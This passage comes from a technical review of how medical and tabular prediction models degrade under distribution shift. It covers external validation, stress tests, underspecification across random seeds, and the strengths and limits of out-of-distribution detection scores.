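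Rockenschaub and colleagues found much the same in intensive care. Only 84 of 572 studies (14.7%) included an external validation. The AUROC was 0.037 lower on average in the external data, and 49.5% of models lost more than 0.05. The changes ranged from a loss of 0.391 to a gain of 0.140. A large gain probably reflects patients who were easier to rank, and does not mean that the model improved. The average loss may be larger for models in general, since researchers who plan an external test may take more care to build a model that will pass it.

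A small drop in AUROC can accompany a large drop in usefulness. In a 2019 competition to predict sepsis, run by the research resource PhysioNet, the entries' AUROCs fell only slightly at a new hospital. The organisers also scored usefulness, which depended on whether a warning came between 12 hours before sepsis began and 3 hours after. By that measure, using the models at the new hospital was worse than making no predictions. Rockenschaub and colleagues could not check how common this is, because too few studies report anything comparable.

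Tan, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock*, tested a neural network on intensive-care patients in Boston and Amsterdam. They fitted it separately on each hospital's data and then on both together. The AUROCs were as follows.

| Data used for fitting | Tested in Boston | Tested in Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Same hospital | 0.83 | 0.89 |
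| Other hospital | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Both hospitals | 0.75 | 0.84 |

The network fitted in Boston scored 0.77 on patients in Amsterdam, 0.12 below the 0.89 that a network fitted in Amsterdam reached on the same patients. Comparing the Boston network only with its own score in Boston, 0.83, would understate the loss as 0.06. Rockenschaub and colleagues recommend reporting the score of a locally fitted model whenever the two groups of patients may differ in how hard they are to rank.

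Tan and colleagues found that, when tested at one of two hospitals, a model fitted on pooled data from both did better than one fitted only on the other hospital's data. At both hospitals, however, the pooled model did worse than a purely local one. They conclude that pooling data improves generalisation, but the pooled data included patients from the hospital that supplied the test cases, so the result does not show how a pooled model would do at a third hospital.

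Even the results between hospitals relied on some local data. Tan and colleagues standardised each hospital's measurements using its own averages and chose a new alarm threshold for every test. The best threshold for the Boston network was 0.27 in Boston and 0.43 in Amsterdam. Some inputs were mostly missing from one database. Blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, was missing from 86.5% of the Amsterdam data and 0.5% of the Boston data.

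If losses depend on how different two hospitals are, a buyer might be able to predict them. In the preprint *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied patients at six hospitals who had had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. They fitted models at each hospital to predict recurrence within five years and tested them at the others. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how different each pair of hospitals was, and the average gap between predicted and observed risk to measure calibration error. The rank correlation between divergence and calibration error was 0.61 for patients who had surgery alone and 0.74 for those who also had chemotherapy.

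Models from Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore had an error below 0.10 in Rotterdam and Yokohama but nearly 0.35 in Graz. Among patients who had surgery alone, 22% at Johns Hopkins were free of recurrence after five years, compared with about 25% in Rotterdam and 24% in Yokohama, and 62% in Graz. A developer who had tested only in Rotterdam and Yokohama would have had two successful external validations on different continents and would have missed the failure in Graz.

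This result is partly to be expected, since a model that learned a recurrence rate of nearly 80% will overestimate risk where the rate is below 40%. The correlation for surgery alone comes from only 20 pairings of five hospitals. Because the pairings share hospitals, they are not independent, and the correlation is less certain than its p-value of 0.004 suggests. Still, comparing outcome rates is a simple way for a hospital to choose between published models, and here the model from the most similar hospital was usually the best calibrated or close to it. A well-calibrated model can still be of little help in deciding whom to treat. Models from Graz were well calibrated at the Cleveland Clinic, but they gave nearly everyone a risk between 20% and 45%.

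### Whether validation is ever finished

Van Calster and colleagues argue that nobody should call a model "validated". Patients and measurement methods differ between places and change over time, so a successful test shows only that the model worked in one setting during one period. They also object to journals requiring an external validation with every new model, because this encourages researchers to report whichever single test went well.

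EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated mortality in a study of 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. It predicted a mortality rate of 5.6% at the start, when the true rate was 4.1%, and 7.6% at the end, when the true rate was 2.8%. Its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, so AUROC alone would not have revealed the growing error.

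Van Calster and colleagues accept that good results would be reassuring, though not a guarantee, if they came from tens of varied, recent sites and differed little between them. The prediction interval expresses this in numbers, as the range of results to expect at a new hospital. Evidence from other sites narrows that range, but only if the new hospital resembles those already tested.

Youssef and colleagues go further and propose replacing external validation with recurring local validation. Each hospital would test the model on its own past records before using it. It would then run the model in silent mode, recording its predictions without showing them to doctors, and compare them with the actual outcomes. After any fine-tuning, it would repeat the tests for as long as the model stayed in use. Youssef and colleagues think this is especially important for models whose inputs reflect how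 a hospital works, such as which tests its doctors order. They would be suspicious of a model that predicted readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

The Epic results support local testing, since even fine-tuned models needed very different cut-offs. But Youssef and colleagues don't quantify the burden, which is heaviest for small hospitals. A hypothetical hospital with 2,000 eligible patients a year, 5% of whom develop the condition, would see 100 cases a year, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within about 8 percentage points. Reaching 246 cases would take two and a half years, by which time the earliest might no longer represent current patients. Three months in silent mode would yield 25 cases and a margin of 16 points. Fine-tuning makes the shortage worse, because the hospital needs separate cases for adjusting the model and for testing it. If specialists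 have to reread images to label the cases, the hospital must also pay for their time.

A small hospital can still detect gross failures. If a model predicts 100 cases in a year and only 37 occur, the same ratio as EuroSCORE's error by 2011, chance is not a plausible explanation. The hospital can also combine its own result with results from other sites. Suppose that, as in the earlier invented example, those results give an expected AUROC of 0.78 with a standard deviation of 0.04. The hospital measures 0.70 on 50 cases, with a standard error of about 0.04. Because the two uncertainties are about equal, both figures get equal weight, and the best estimate is 0.74, with a 95% range of about 0.68 to 0.80.

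External validation and local testing are therefore complementary, and outside evidence is most useful to the hospitals least able to gather their own. But the calculation assumes that the small hospital is like the sites already tested. In intensive care, most published tests use the same two American databases, so that assumption is hard to defend for a rural hospital or one outside the United States.

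## Stress tests with the data already in hand

A hospital with no labelled cases of its own cannot run an external validation, but it or the supplier can still run harder tests on the model using existing labelled data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call these stress tests in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The tester designs inputs to probe a particular weakness and observes the model's outputs.

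A stress test can reveal failures only under conditions someone has thought to test, so the model may still fail under others.

### Results by subgroup

In the simplest stress test, the tester splits the held-out cases by a recorded feature, such as age band, ward or make of machine, and calculates the same metrics for each part. The tester should choose the features before looking at the errors, because anyone who picks a group afterwards can make any imperfect model look bad by selecting the cases it got wrong.

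Small groups give unreliable results, especially when developers use subgroup scores to choose between models. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares ways of correcting models that rely on shortcuts. In all but one of its datasets the smallest groups had only two cases, and the scores used to choose a model greatly overestimated its later test performance. A model with a true accuracy of 60% gets both cases right 36% of the time, so a developer who tries ten such models will almost certainly find at least one with a perfect score.

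Often nobody has recorded the feature that matters. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, proposes a way to find the affected cases without it. The tester applies the same small disturbance to every training case and flags those whose predictions change. Kumar reasons that a model uses one shared rule for all the cases that fit a shortcut but fits the exceptions one by one, so its predictions for the exceptions are more fragile. On Waterbirds, a standard set of bird pictures with a built-in shortcut, giving the flagged cases more weight in retraining raised accuracy in the worst group from 57.3% to 80.8%. Retraining with the true group labels gave 85.8%, so the flagged cases must have included many of the exceptions. The method needs the training data, which the buyer of a proprietary model rarely has.

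### Reweighting towards the worst plausible mix

A weak subgroup matters more if it is larger in the target setting. In an invented example, a model is 92% accurate overall but only 60% accurate on patients over 80, who make up 5% of the test set. Its accuracy on everyone else must be

(0.92 − 0.05 × 0.60) / 0.95 = 0.937.

At a hospital where 40% of patients are over 80, its overall accuracy would be

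0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.937 = 0.80.

The tester can get the same answer by counting each patient over 80 as 0.40/0.05 = 8 patients and each younger one as 0.60/0.95 = 0.63. These weights also work for calibration and the AUROC. Averaging the two groups' AUROCs would not work, because the AUROC also compares patients in one group with patients in the other.

To find the worst plausible mix, the tester sets a range for each group's share, perhaps from the records of hospitals that might buy the model. The tester then gives the groups with the lowest accuracy the largest shares the ranges allow. The tester can also start from the tolerance and calculate which mix would breach it. If the hospital requires 85% accuracy, the model in the example falls short once patients over 80 exceed 26% of the total, so the hospital only has to judge whether their share could get that high.

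Reweighting makes the estimate less certain. If the test set has 2,000 patients, only 100 of them are over 80. The original accuracy of 92% has a margin of error of about 1 percentage point, but the reweighted 80% has a margin of about 4.

The calculation also assumes that accuracy within each group stays the same. It would be wrong if the new hospital's patients over 80 were sicker than those in the test set. Nor can any weight make up for missing cases. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, write the training and target distributions as mixtures of the same domains, such as hospitals or regions, in different proportions:

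P = Σ q_d P_d,

where P_d is the distribution within domain d and q_d is its share. If a domain's share of the test data is zero, multiplying it by eight still gives zero.

### Controlled changes to the inputs

Testers can create some of the missing cases by changing one thing in each existing case. They then run the model again and compare each new prediction with the original. If a change, such as slightly brightening an X-ray, should not affect the answer, they do not need labels, because a large difference between the two predictions means at least one is wrong. Comparing case by case matters because average accuracy can hide the problem. If a change turns 5% of decisions from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same.

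Other changes remove information, so some loss is legitimate and the tester has to measure how much. *TabFSBench* (2025) is a benchmark for models that lose or gain whole columns of a table. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) follows it in measuring the relative change

Δ = (mᵢ − m₀) / m₀,

where m₀ is the score with every column intact and mᵢ the score after i columns have changed. A fall in accuracy from 0.90 to 0.81, for instance, is a change of −10%.

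A tester can often alter existing data to mimic a known difference between the training data and the new setting. For example, blood urea nitrogen was missing from 86.5% of the Amsterdam records, so before a septic-shock model moved there from Boston, its developers could have deleted that measurement from the same share of the Boston records. If a hospital is about to adopt new diagnostic codes, a tester can translate old records into the new codes and run them through the model. To imitate a new scanner, a tester can change the contrast, sharpness or file format of existing images.

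These imitations are imperfect. Doctors do not skip blood tests at random, so deleting values at random does not match how they go missing in practice. An artificial change may also alter more than the tester intended, as when the image generator in the *RoentMod* study enlarged the heart.

D'Amour and colleagues made controlled changes to the inputs of a neural network that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. The data came from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Doctors diagnose the condition from creatinine in the blood. Staff usually measure it in the morning but run extra tests at other times on patients who need closer watching. The time of a test therefore indicates how worried the staff are, and this link may differ in another hospital. The researchers shifted the test times in each patient's record, and in a second experiment they also removed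 all blood tests outside a basic panel. Performance fell, especially after both changes, so the network was relying partly on hospital routine. Not all of the loss is evidence of a shortcut, because kidney function varies over the day and the deleted tests carried some medical information.

### Retraining with different random seeds

In 2020 researchers usually blamed such failures on a conflict between the training data and the intended use. If a chest tube predicts a collapsed lung in the training data, the model with the best held-out score will use the tube. D'Amour and colleagues identified a different cause, which they called underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models with equally good held-out scores. Which one it returns then depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made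 in training, including the network's starting values.

They illustrated the idea with a textbook model of an epidemic. In a population of N, the number of infected people I changes at the rate

dI/dt = βIS/N − I/D,

where S is the number of people still susceptible, β the transmission rate and D the number of days a person stays infectious. At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. Early data reveal this difference but not β or D. Suppose one fit gives β = 0.3 and D = 10, and another β = 0.7 and D = 2 (invented numbers). Both imply growth of 0.2 a day and match the early data equally well. But in the first epidemic about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second less than 5%.

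D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in a neural network by training it several times, changing only the seed or another small detail. They confirmed that the resulting models had nearly equal held-out scores, then gave them all the same stress test. If the models differ on it by more than sampling error can explain, the training procedure does not determine how a model behaves on that test.

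Ten copies of a network for detecting diabetic eye disease differed from one another more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. There were only 287 photographs from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but the smaller sample did not easily explain the greater variation (p = 0.007). Two of the copies had almost the same calibration on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one.

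The researchers trained 15 copies of the kidney network, with five seeds for each of three network designs. The copies had similar held-out scores, but the scores spread out once the researchers altered the times and blood tests. Even two copies that differed only in their seed mostly changed their decisions at different points in patients' records. The held-out test would not have distinguished these two copies, so a hospital could have received either one.

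The evidence from a third medical network, which classifies skin conditions, is weaker. Ten copies of the network varied in accuracy on different skin types. The researchers shuffled the skin types among the images to see how much accuracy would vary on random groups. Only one of the four skin types tested stood out from the random groups (p = 0.03). With four tests, the probability of getting at least one result that extreme by chance is about 11%, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory.

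Underspecification also affects linear models. Some genetic variants occur together so often that a model can use any one of them in place of the others. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models of eye pressure, each using a different selection of these near-duplicates. The models performed about equally well on British participants in UK Biobank but very differently from one another on participants classed as non-British. The rank correlation between their scores on the two groups was only 0.135. Anyone can read the weights in a linear model, but reading them would not have revealed which of two near-duplicate variants would still predict eye pressure in another population.

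A stress test result therefore applies to one trained copy, and a supplier who retrains a model needs to test it again. The buyer of a proprietary model can ask the supplier how much the results varied between copies. Developers can also use stress tests to choose between copies, often without losing held-out performance. In a preliminary experiment, a kidney network trained without time stamps did as well on the held-out data as one trained with them.

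The model may be unsafe even if all the copies agree. For example, every copy of a collapsed-lung model might learn to rely on the chest tube. D'Amour and colleagues also found that performance on one stress test often predicted performance on another poorly, even among copies of the same language model. A model that performs well on noisy data may still fail when a field is missing.

### Accuracy on the line

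Other evidence suggests that held-out scores are more informative than these experiments imply. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classifiers to large neural networks. They plotted each model's in-distribution accuracy against its OOD accuracy. On many pairs of datasets the points fell almost exactly on a line,

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a + b · Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy),

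where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches out the differences near 0% and 100%. The line explained 99.6% of the variation between models for ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, and a second test set built to the same recipe. For satellite images from later years it explained 98.4%.

Models on such a line still lose accuracy on the new data, but the model that was more accurate in-distribution remains more accurate. With a = −0.5 and b = 1 (invented values), a model that is 90% accurate in-distribution falls to 78%, and one that is 95% accurate falls to 87%. A tester needs labelled target data to estimate a and b. Until some exist, the finding can help the tester choose between models but not predict how accurate they will be.

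This is compatible with the results on random seeds. Miller and colleagues compared models across a wide range of accuracy, while D'Amour and colleagues compared copies with nearly the same held-out score. A line can fit the whole range well and still not explain the differences between those copies. Among 50 copies of one ImageNet network, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points on the ordinary test images and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones.

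Miller and colleagues also found exceptions, such as Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting breast cancer that has spread. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% at a new hospital. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs did not remove this variation.

### When the line bends or reverses

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that wrong labels combined with shortcuts can reverse the positive relation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy. They trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region predicted the label, and added random errors to the labels. Among the networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, higher in-distribution accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. The relation was positive without the label errors,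 and positive but weaker when the networks had not memorised all the wrong labels.

A model cannot fit a wrong label using the features that matter, so it must give some weight to irrelevant ones. As an invented example, suppose it gives a little weight to 200 irrelevant features, and in the new setting each moves the score by 0.01 in the wrong direction. Together they move it by 2, which may be enough to reverse the decision. More data can make this worse, because a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise. In a simulation with noisy labels, larger training sets raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy.

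Sanyal and colleagues added the shortcut and the label errors artificially, so their experiments do not show how often a reversal happens in practice. Shortcuts and label errors are common in medicine, however, and even expert radiologists often disagree about labels.

The relation can also be curved. Sanyal and colleagues cite Liang and others (2023), who found this when the mix of subpopulations changed. The same improvement in overall accuracy may then help a rare group a great deal at one level of performance and hardly at all at another.

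In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue that a test can reveal a shortcut only if the shortcut becomes misleading in the new data. When that happens, relying on the shortcut raises a model's accuracy in-distribution and lowers it elsewhere, so the line should disappear. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined still show the line. They conclude that these benchmarks do not test for harmful shortcuts, and that success on them is not evidence that a model is free of them.

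The 2018 pneumonia study fits this argument. Its five experimental networks' ranking on the held-out data was exactly reversed on the Indiana data. This evidence is only suggestive, because the networks had different training sets and few Indiana images showed pneumonia.

A benchmark that contains misleading shortcuts can still show OOD accuracy rising with in-distribution accuracy if it pools different kinds of cases. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard benchmarks for subsets in which higher in-distribution accuracy predicted lower OOD accuracy. Such a search will turn up some subsets by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation here because some of the subsets contained more than half of the OOD cases and the images in them had recognisable features in common.

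### Results on tables of records

Most of this evidence comes from images, but hospitals and banks often work with tabular data. Gardner and colleagues built TableShift, a benchmark of 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, and tested 19 methods on it. The table shows how much accuracy a well-tuned model built from decision trees lost on seven of the tasks.

| Prediction | What differs in the new data | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
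|---|---|---|
| Student's next answer is correct | School | 34.5 |
| Borrower repays a home-equity loan | Estimated risk level | 22.6 |
| College has a low completion rate | Type of institution | 11.2 |
| Sepsis within six hours | Length of stay | 6.1 |
| Diabetes | Race | 4.5 |
| Voting in a presidential election | Region | 2.6 |
| Income of at least $56,000 | Region | 1.3 |

Gardner and colleagues included only tasks with a statistically significant loss of accuracy, so the average would exaggerate what a typical model loses. Across all the tasks, they found a correlation of 0.81 between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. Part of that correlation probably arises because some tasks are harder than others both in-distribution and OOD, and that part does not help anyone choose between two models for the same task. No method consistently beat the standard tree-based models.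 Training methods designed to resist shift narrowed the gap between in-distribution and OOD accuracy mainly by lowering in-distribution accuracy.

The losses were larger where the frequency of the outcome had changed more (a correlation of 0.71). Even before any labelled target data exist, a hospital or bank often knows roughly how common the outcome is among its own patients or borrowers, and can compare that with the frequency in the training data. A large difference is a reason to expect a larger loss.

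Later studies test tabular foundation models, which developers train in advance on many tables. The user supplies labelled rows from a new table, and the model makes predictions without further training. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine such models on three TableShift datasets. They report losses in AUROC of 0.003 to 0.060 and conclude that every model gets worse under shift, although their results include some slight improvements. Their in-distribution test set for home-equity loans had only 278 cases, which gives an AUROC a margin of error of about 0.06, as large as the largest reported loss.

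The choice of metric also matters in the loan results. The tree-based model in TableShift lost 22.6 points of accuracy on this task, whereas the foundation models lost no more than 0.060 in AUROC. The comparison is rough because the models differ. However, the main change in this dataset is in how many borrowers repay, which can affect accuracy at a fixed threshold much more than ranking. A bank that uses the model only to rank applicants might therefore tolerate the shift, but one that approves loans above a fixed score would need to reset the threshold first.

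## Detecting single inputs unlike the training data

External validation and stress tests evaluate a model on cases collected beforehand. Once the model is in use, it will also receive inputs that no test covered, such as an X-ray from a machine with a failing sensor or a record with a misplaced decimal point. Most models return a prediction for these just as they do for any other input. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection checks whether each input resembles the training data before anyone acts on the prediction.

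The check works as a gate. Software gives each input x a score S(x), which is higher the more x resembles the training data, and compares it with a threshold λ:

- if S(x) ≥ λ, the system passes on the model's prediction;
- if S(x) < λ, the system flags the input and withholds the prediction.

The operator decides whether the system should abstain on a flagged input, hand the case to a person or fall back on a simpler rule. In the hospitals' X-ray queue, a flagged image could keep its original place, so a false flag would do little harm. A system that controls an aircraft cannot simply abstain, so its designers need a safe fallback.

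### Three common scores

A neural network that sorts inputs into classes ends by computing one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z_k into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP),

S(x) = max_k p_k.

A network that gives an X-ray a 98% probability of either pneumonia or no pneumonia has a maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 0.98. With two classes, the lowest possible MSP is 0.5, which occurs when the probabilities are evenly split. Using MSP to detect unfamiliar inputs means assuming that the network will split its probabilities evenly on them.

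The energy score is

S(x) = log Σ_k exp(z_k).

The energy score, whose sign some papers reverse, depends on the size of the logits, whereas softmax depends only on the differences between them. For example, logits of 4 and 0 give the same MSP (0.982) as logits of 10 and 6, but the energy scores are 4.02 and 10.02. The assumption is that a familiar input contains strong evidence for at least one class, and so produces at least one large logit.

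The Mahalanobis distance uses the network's features, the numbers it computes in the layer just before the logits. Developers average the features of the training cases in each class k to get a centre μ_k. They also estimate a covariance matrix C, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. For a new input with features h, the squared distance to the nearest centre is

D² = min_k (h − μ_k)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ_k),

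and the score is S(x) = −D². With a single feature, D is the number of standard deviations from the centre. With several, it also allows for correlation. Suppose the features were height and weight, with a correlation of 0.9 (an invented figure). A patient two standard deviations above average in both would be at a distance of 2.1. A patient two standard deviations above average in height and two below in weight would be at 8.9, because that combination is so rare.

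The buyer of a proprietary model can usually calculate only the MSP, because the energy score requires the logits and the Mahalanobis distance requires the features. A buyer can also fit a separate detector to the raw inputs without using the model, but this requires the training data or a good sample of them. Otherwise, the supplier has to build the gate and report its flags.

### Setting the threshold without OOD examples

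Developers seldom have examples of the unfamiliar inputs the model will meet, so they usually set the threshold, λ, to pass a large share of in-distribution data, typically 95% (Ming, Yin and Li, 2021, *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*). With 2,000 held-out in-distribution cases, they would sort the scores and set λ at about the 100th lowest.

This fixes the rate of false flags at about 5%, as long as ordinary inputs keep resembling the held-out ones. It doesn't determine how many OOD inputs the gate will catch. To measure that, researchers supply a set of OOD inputs and report the share that the gate misses at the 95% threshold. They also report an AUROC, which here is the probability that a random OOD input is scored as less familiar than a random in-distribution one. Both results depend on which OOD inputs the researchers chose.

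Even a good detector can produce mostly false flags. In an invented example, a hospital runs 10,000 X-rays through a gate that catches 80% of OOD inputs and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If 1% of the X-rays are OOD, the gate catches 80 of those 100 and wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900. Only 80 of its 575 flags are right, or 14%. In general, if a share π of inputs is OOD, the gate catches a share d of them and it wrongly flags a share f of the others, then the share of flags that are right is

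πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

This detector would have an excellent benchmark result, an AUROC of 0.96, if the scores of in-distribution and OOD inputs follow normal distributions with the same spread. Under the same assumption, the hospital could lower the rate of false flags to 1%, but the detector would then catch only 56% of OOD inputs, and 36% of its flags would be right. If a scanner breaks and 20% of the X-rays are OOD, 80% of the flags would be right at the original threshold.

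Whether 14% is acceptable depends partly on how long each flag takes to review. Staff would review 575 images to find 80, and the gate would still miss 20. A hospital may consider this worthwhile if each review takes a minute, but staff who find that six in seven flags are false may stop taking them seriously.

### What detectors catch in intensive-care records

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, compared 24 detection methods on the intensive-care databases eICU (54,826 patients after filtering) and MIMIC (18,180). For the methods that need a prediction model, they trained three kinds of neural network to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data.

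They created OOD patients in three ways. In one test, a detector fitted to one database had to recognise patients from the other. In another, patients over 70 were in-distribution and younger patients were OOD. In the last, they corrupted real records by multiplying one value by 10, 100 or 1,000. The table gives the AUROCs of two scores calculated from one of the networks, a ResNet.

| OOD inputs | eICU, Mahalanobis | eICU, MSP | MIMIC, Mahalanobis | MIMIC, MSP |
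|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients from the other database | 0.969 | 0.636 | 0.997 | 0.195 |
| Patients aged 70 or under | 0.516 | 0.471 | 0.554 | 0.539 |
| One value × 10 | 0.744 | 0.494 | 0.724 | 0.522 |
| One value × 100 | 0.889 | 0.351 | 0.818 | 0.380 |
| One value × 1,000 | 0.913 | 0.168 | 0.854 | 0.231 |

The Mahalanobis distance detected grossly corrupted records well and improved as the corruption became more severe, while the MSP did poorly and got worse. The MSP's AUROC of 0.168 means that a record with a value a thousand times too large was scored as more familiar than a genuine record about five times in six.

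A simple model shows how an absurd input can produce a more confident prediction than a normal one. Suppose a model calculates the log-odds of death as 0.05 × (blood pressure − 100). A pressure of 120 gives log-odds of 1, or a probability of 73%. If someone types 1,200 instead, the log-odds are 55 and the probability is practically 100%, because the formula extends the same trend indefinitely. Two of the three kinds of network behaved this way. The third, a transformer, did better, with an MSP AUROC of 0.713 at the largest corruption in eICU, but in a small demonstration its confidence also rose in some directions away from the data. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) had already concluded in *Trust Issues* that uncertainty estimates do not reliably identify OOD patients in health records.

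A simple range check based on an operational design domain would also reject a blood pressure of 1,200. A distance score is more useful when each value is in range but the combination is implausible.

No method could tell younger patients from older ones much better than chance. This is partly unavoidable, since a patient of 69 may differ very little from one of 71, and failing to separate them does no harm if the model works equally well for both. But overlap does not explain the results for values multiplied by ten, which always leave a real error in the record. On that test the best method, which compares the density of the data around a record with the density around its neighbours, scored 0.844 in eICU and 0.784 in MIMIC.

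The near-perfect scores between databases are less useful than they look. If a hospital installed a model trained on the other database, the gate would flag most of its patients. The hospital would learn at once that its data differ from the training data, but not which predictions are wrong.

*Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI* (Azizmalayeri, 2026), a University of Amsterdam thesis, provides some evidence that flagging OOD patients is useful. Predictions were worse for these patients both when comparing the quality of intensive-care units and when predicting which patients will fall. An intensive-care unit that treats many unusual patients could therefore get an unfair rating. But Azizmalayeri also concludes that current methods detect obvious cases and struggle with subtle shifts, as the benchmark had found.

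The thesis also proposes using these methods in external validation to identify the shifted cases in the test data. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026), a related preprint, uses a generative model to measure how similar individual patients are. Testers could then report a model's performance separately for patients who resemble its training cases and those who do not, which would help explain poor average performance.

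### Whether the scores measure unfamiliarity at all

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that these failures come from the scores themselves, so better tuning will not remove them. The MSP and the energy score measure how clearly the network favours one of its known labels. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features are from those of the training cases. None of these scores measures the probability that the input came from a different distribution.

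A network trained on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks classified them with 95% accuracy. The Mahalanobis distance separated pictures of dogs from these familiar pictures with an AUROC of only 0.537. Training had required the network to distinguish cats from vehicles but not from dogs, so it represented cats and dogs almost identically.

To find out how general this problem is, Li and colleagues tested an oracle, a detector given information no real detector would have. For each pairing of four networks trained on ImageNet with three sets of OOD pictures, they trained a linear classifier on the network's features, using labels marking which pictures were OOD, and tested it on new pictures from the same sources. Even this classifier could not cleanly separate the harder OOD pictures. With the largest network they examined, trained on internet-scale data, its AUROC on the hardest set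 was still below 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

Li and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible, which is slightly too strong. Their oracle is a linear classifier, which can miss differences that a classifier with a curved boundary would detect, so it only approximates the best possible detector. The limit also applies only to that network's features, and a separate detector could use other information in the image.

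A second source of error in the experiment was that most feature dimensions were irrelevant to whether a picture was OOD and added noise to the distance. Keeping only the most useful dimensions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the researchers needed the OOD pictures to choose those dimensions, and the best choice for one set of OOD pictures made detection worse on others.

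Scores based on the logits fail in a different way, because a familiar input can be hard to label. Many ImageNet pictures show several objects, so the network splits its probability among several correct answers. Scores based on uncertainty separated these pictures from OOD ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Some OOD pictures also received confident labels. Across 14 networks, more than 60% of OOD pictures passed the 95% threshold on average. A pneumonia model could likewise score a borderline case as unfamiliar and a picture of a hand as a clear negative.

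An obvious alternative is to estimate the density p(x) of the training data directly and flag inputs where it is low. By Bayes' rule, though, the probability that an input is OOD depends on the ratio

p(x | OOD) / p(x),

and the top half is unknown. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a single measurement that has a mean of 0 in the training data and 2 in the OOD data, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. A detector that uses the true training density flags values far from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC works out at 0.86. A detector that flags only high values reaches 0.92. The cruder rule wins because it happens to look in the right direction, which nobody could have known without OOD examples.

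Developers can include examples of unfamiliar inputs in training, but these help mainly with similar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards, porcupines and a third class, "other", using cups and skyscrapers as examples. It correctly put bottles and cans in the third class but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Another method uses a large collection of outside pictures and trains the network to give every class equal probability on them. This improved detection on most benchmarks, but it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed. That loss would matter to a hospital with a new scanner, which would rather have a model that still works on its images than one that rejects them.

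### Shortcuts make detection harder

If a model relies on a shortcut, an input that contains only the shortcut can look like training data. Ming and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background partly predicts whether a picture shows a waterbird or a landbird. They varied how strongly the background predicted the type of bird in the training data, then tested detection on scenes of land and water that contained neither kind of bird.

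With the energy score and the 95% threshold, the detector missed 59.9% of these scenes when the background was unrelated to the type of bird, and 74.4% when 90% of each type had its usual background. This increase could be chance, because results varied by about 12 percentage points between training runs and there were only four runs per setting. Even if it is real, most of the failure was present when the model could not use the background as a shortcut.

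The evidence is stronger for pictures unrelated to birds or landscapes. For one collection of everyday scenes, the share that went undetected rose from 19.7% to 57.4%. Relying on the background had apparently made the network's outputs less useful for detecting any unfamiliar picture.

On Waterbirds, changing the score helped far more with unrelated pictures than with the empty landscapes. In the setting where 70% of each type of bird had its usual background, the Mahalanobis distance missed 0.8% of the unrelated pictures, compared with 47.5% for the MSP. It missed 69.4% of the landscapes, compared with 74.7% for the MSP. The best of the five scores Ming and colleagues compared, which measures how strongly pairs of features occur together, missed 58.3% of the landscapes. On a simpler set of coloured digits, that score missed only 4.3% of the OOD pictures that shared the shortcut, compared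 with 43.0% for the MSP. They also found that the network classified 93.9% of the water scenes without birds as waterbirds.

For the collapsed-lung model that relies on a chest tube, the corresponding case is a patient who still has the tube after the lung has recovered. The model could predict a collapse with high confidence, and the gate could accept the prediction. An emergency patient with a collapsed lung and no tube is a more dangerous case. If the features mainly encode whether a tube is present, that patient's image will resemble the many training images of healthy lungs, and a gate built on those features would accept it as familiar.

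### Familiar inputs can still produce errors

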